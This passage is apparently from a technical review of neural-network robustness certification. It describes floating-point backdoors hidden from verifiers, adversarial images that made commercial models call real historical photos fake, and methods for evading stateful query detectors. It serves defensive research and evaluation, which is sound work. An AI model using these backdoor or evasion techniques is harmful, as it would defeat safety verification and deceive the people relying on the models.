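For example, let $\omega = 2^{24}$. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $\omega + 1$ rounds back to $\omega$. Suppose a unit in the network adds 512 ones, then $\omega$, then $-\omega$. Adding them in that order gives 512. If the hardware instead starts with $\omega$ and adds the ones one at a time before $-\omega$, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

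A careful verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so its range always contains the exact answer. But if it adds from left to right, it gets a range from 512 to 512, which does not include the 0 that another machine would produce. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that this can happen whatever fixed order the verifier uses, if the deployed program may use a different one. Their proofs cover interval bounds and the more precise methods built on linear bounds.

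To show the consequences, they hid backdoors in an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.1. A small added unit computes a sum like the one above and, depending on the result, either leaves the network's predictions unchanged or scrambles them. The network's accuracy was 98.11% in normal operation and 0.11% with the backdoor active. The trigger is a property of the computer, so the input needs no special pattern.

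They built two networks that respond to numerical precision and three that respond to the order of addition, then ran ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 test digits. A set-up passed only if it certified none of the digits. They also ran the order-based networks in eight environments that differed in software library, processor type and the number of images processed at once.

| Backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
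|---|---|---|
| Precision | Those with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Processing ten images at once instead of one, a seemingly harmless change, switched the Order1 backdoor off with the PyTorch library on a graphics card but switched it on with the Flux library on an ordinary processor. Order3 never activated in these tests because very few orders of addition trigger it, but a verifier said to cover every possible run should still not certify that network.

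Earlier attacks exploited narrower weaknesses. As Szász and colleagues recount, Zombori and colleagues used numerical errors inside a verifier's solver in 2021. An attack by Jia and Rinard the same year worked only if the verifier and the deployed network used different precision. In 2025 Shanmugavelu and colleagues produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

The backdoors require an attacker who can supply or modify the network, not just alter an image. They also use enormous weights that cancel out. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when the proven margin is close to zero. Still, some evidence suggests that problems can arise without a malicious designer. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark aimed at floating-point errors, on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong, and report that results in the 2025 verification competition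 differed across hardware.

A verifier for the deployed network would have to model its number format, its rounding rules and the order of every addition, including the effects of the hardware, library and batch size. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help unless the network also runs that way. The problem is easiest when the deployed program always adds in the same known order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound if the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding.

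If the order of addition can vary, the verifier must use bounds that cover every order. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't achieve this, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard. The verifier could instead widen the bounds on each sum by a worst-case rounding error that holds for all orders in a given precision, but it would then certify fewer inputs. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces numbers evenly and makes rounding error easier to limit.

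### Retraining changes what a verifier can prove

A certificate applies to one set of weights. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks had almost identical accuracy, but the share of digits certified at a radius of 0.007 differed by 83 percentage points between the best and worst.

They repeated the experiment with a safety-related task, recognising frost in images of the Martian surface. These networks were about 84% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.198 percentage points. At the largest radius tested, 0.0009, the verifier certified an average of 39.1% of images, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. At smaller radii, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points.

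This makes small improvements hard to interpret. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness whose largest reported gains ranged from about 2 to 10 percentage points, and none gave a confidence interval. However, Le and Cao trained their own networks in the ordinary way, whereas many of the surveyed methods train specifically for certification, which may produce less variation. Their estimate of the spread is also rough because they used only ten networks and 100 images per task.

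A designer might train several networks and keep the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao tested whether such an advantage carries over to other images by splitting the 100 images into halves and correlating the networks' results on the two. The correlation was at least 96.6% on MNIST but ranged from 31.1% to 83.4% on the Mars images. Chance could explain much of the weaker agreement on the Mars images, because each half had only 50 images and the networks differed less. The safe procedure is to choose the network using one set of images and report its results on another.

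None of this invalidates an individual certificate. But the variation affects how many natural inputs a certified check rejects, and routine retraining could turn a usable check into one that rejects most inputs.

### Inputs outside the test set

Certified accuracy comes from a fixed set of test inputs and tells us nothing definite about a new one. In 2025, Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argued that this undermines much of the research on certification. They contrast local robustness with global robustness, which requires

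$$\|x_1 - x_2\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1) = f(x_2) \quad\text{for all inputs } x_1 \text{ and } x_2.$$

No useful classifier on real-valued inputs can meet this condition, however small epsilon is. Any two inputs with different labels can be connected by a series of steps, each no longer than epsilon. The label must change at some step, and the inputs at the two ends of that step break the condition. Every such classifier therefore also has inputs, right at the boundary between labels, where it is not locally robust at any radius.

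In their example, a linear classifier learns from five points on a line and places its boundary at about 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.7, so testing only the training data suggests that the classifier is robust up to a radius of 0.0054. A new input at 0.6946 has no robustness. They also searched five real networks for violations by giving a verifier two copies of each. In under a minute per network, the verifier found two inputs no more than 0.001 apart that three of the networks labelled differently. The search ran out of time on the other two, which were convolutional.

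They conclude from this that competition results declaring networks robust are "necessarily incorrect". That goes too far, because the competition covers particular inputs, and a proof for one image remains true whatever the model does elsewhere. Their objection does apply to anyone who treats a high score on test images as proof that the whole model is robust.

They consider several ways to still support a broader claim. Sampling from an assumed distribution of inputs gives only a probabilistic result, which may fail if real inputs differ from the training data. Ruling out impossible inputs could help if it left a gap between the classes, but they know of no robustness research that does this.

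The remaining option is to let the model abstain, as Leino and colleagues' GloRo networks do. The condition then applies only to pairs of inputs that the model accepts, and by the midpoint argument a useful classifier can satisfy it. Izza and Marques-Silva describe this as a move from testing robustness after training to training for it.

Their argument supports running the verifier on each input as it arrives. This check doesn't depend on new inputs resembling the test set, because each accepted input has its own certificate. The test set still matters for estimating how many inputs the check will reject and how accurate the accepted labels will be.

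### Systems that certificates do not reach

Existing certification methods work on models far smaller than the commercial systems that answer questions about images. Those systems also reply in free text, so a designer would first have to define which replies count as the same answer. Zhang and colleagues showed that these systems are vulnerable by altering eight photographs of well-documented historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news" in the internal representations of public image models. When they asked commercial models whether the events were real, Grok 4.2 called them fake 97.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 37.5% of the time. They conclude that no existing defence for such systems is scalable, provable and robust in practice.

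Detection can sometimes catch an attack that fools the model. Zhang and colleagues showed three commercial models a portrait and an altered copy, and all three identified them as different people. When asked which image had been manipulated, all three picked the right one from its visible noise. This was a single pair of images, and the attack limited the pixel changes but did nothing else to make the noise less visible. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to hide the noise.

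Attackers can also retry. If a detector stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 gets through. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers could test variants on a private account before publishing one.

They also mention cryptographic integrity checks, which tie an image to the camera that took it. These checks test the image's history directly rather than through a proxy property, but they can't detect a sticker that someone put on a real stop sign before the picture was taken.

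Ordinary norm-based certificates don't cover patches such as that sticker. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels in a colour image can change 75 values by up to 1 each, so the L-infinity distance can reach 1 and the L2 distance 8.7. Unless a verifier can handle patches specifically, a detector may be the only available check, though it gives no guarantee.

### Detecting a search across many requests

Attackers without access to the model or a good substitute have to learn about it by sending queries. Many of their methods send thousands of nearly identical images and use each answer to choose the next image. A stateful detector stores information about past queries and checks for this pattern, which can't be seen in any single image. It can act before the attacker finds an adversarial example.

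The difficulty is that harmless users send similar images too, for example successive frames from a security camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use two phases to tell them apart:

1. **Similarity.** The detector rounds pixel values coarsely, using a secret random offset, and compares randomly chosen strips of pixels with those from earlier queries. Queries with enough matching strips form a group.
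2. **Trend.** Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector follows the probability that the model gives to the first query's class. It flags the group if a statistical test finds that successive values are correlated, as they should be when each query builds on earlier answers.

They tested it on five query-based attacks, hiding the first 50 queries of each attack among thousands of dataset images and camera stills. They compared it with Blacklight, an earlier detector that relies on similarity alone. The table shows the results averaged over the five attacks.

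| Detector | CIFAR-10, detected | CIFAR-10, false positives | ImageNet, detected | ImageNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The new detector found attacks after an average of no more than 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. In a separate test, it flagged none of the 100 sequences of successive camera stills on either dataset, while Blacklight with standard settings flagged nearly all of them. The paper defines the false positive rate sometimes as a share of harmless queries and sometimes as a share of flagged ones, so the comparison between detectors is more useful than the exact rates.

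Similarity is also a proxy that an attacker can target. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by changing one random pixel in each strip by a single rounding step, which kept the images similar but stopped their stored fingerprints from matching. Their own detector uses a secret offset and random rounding, which make this evasion harder.

To test that, they used OARS, an adaptive attack that first probes a detector to learn how much noise will get past it. They applied it to two query-based attacks, with 20 images per dataset and a limit of 50,000 queries. Neither attack succeeded on any image. Without a defence, the attacks typically need 20,000 to 35,000 queries. On ImageNet, the two attacks succeeded against Blacklight on 35% and 55% of images. No successes in 20 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

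This test covered only the similarity phase. The full detector is easier to evade than that phase alone, because the second phase clears some of the groups the first flags. An attacker could try to break up the trend by sending queries in random order, where the attack allows it, or by mixing in similar images whose answers the attack does not need. Lee and colleagues did not test such an attack.

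Stateful detection also does little against transferred attacks. Zhang and colleagues prepared their images on public models, so the target might receive only one query.

### What a detector can claim

The evidence for the stateful detector supports the claim that attackers need more queries when the similarity phase is active, provided they can learn about the model only through queries and use one of the tested methods. It doesn't support the claim that attacks are impossible, or that the detector stops an attacker who has a good substitute for the model.

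A detector that examines single inputs can also increase the distortion an attacker needs. Carlini and Wagner measured a fivefold increase for dropout uncertainty. Such an increase is useful if the attacker can't make a change that large, or if people would notice it.

To support such a claim, a designer should state what the attacker knows and can do, including how many queries and accounts the attacker can use. The main result should be the resources an attacker needs to reach a given success rate with and without the detector, using the strongest adaptive attack available against the complete system. For a stateful detector, this attack should target both phases together. The designer should measure the false positive rate on realistic traffic, in which most queries are harmless.

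The measured effort is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because a better attack can succeed with less effort against the same detector.
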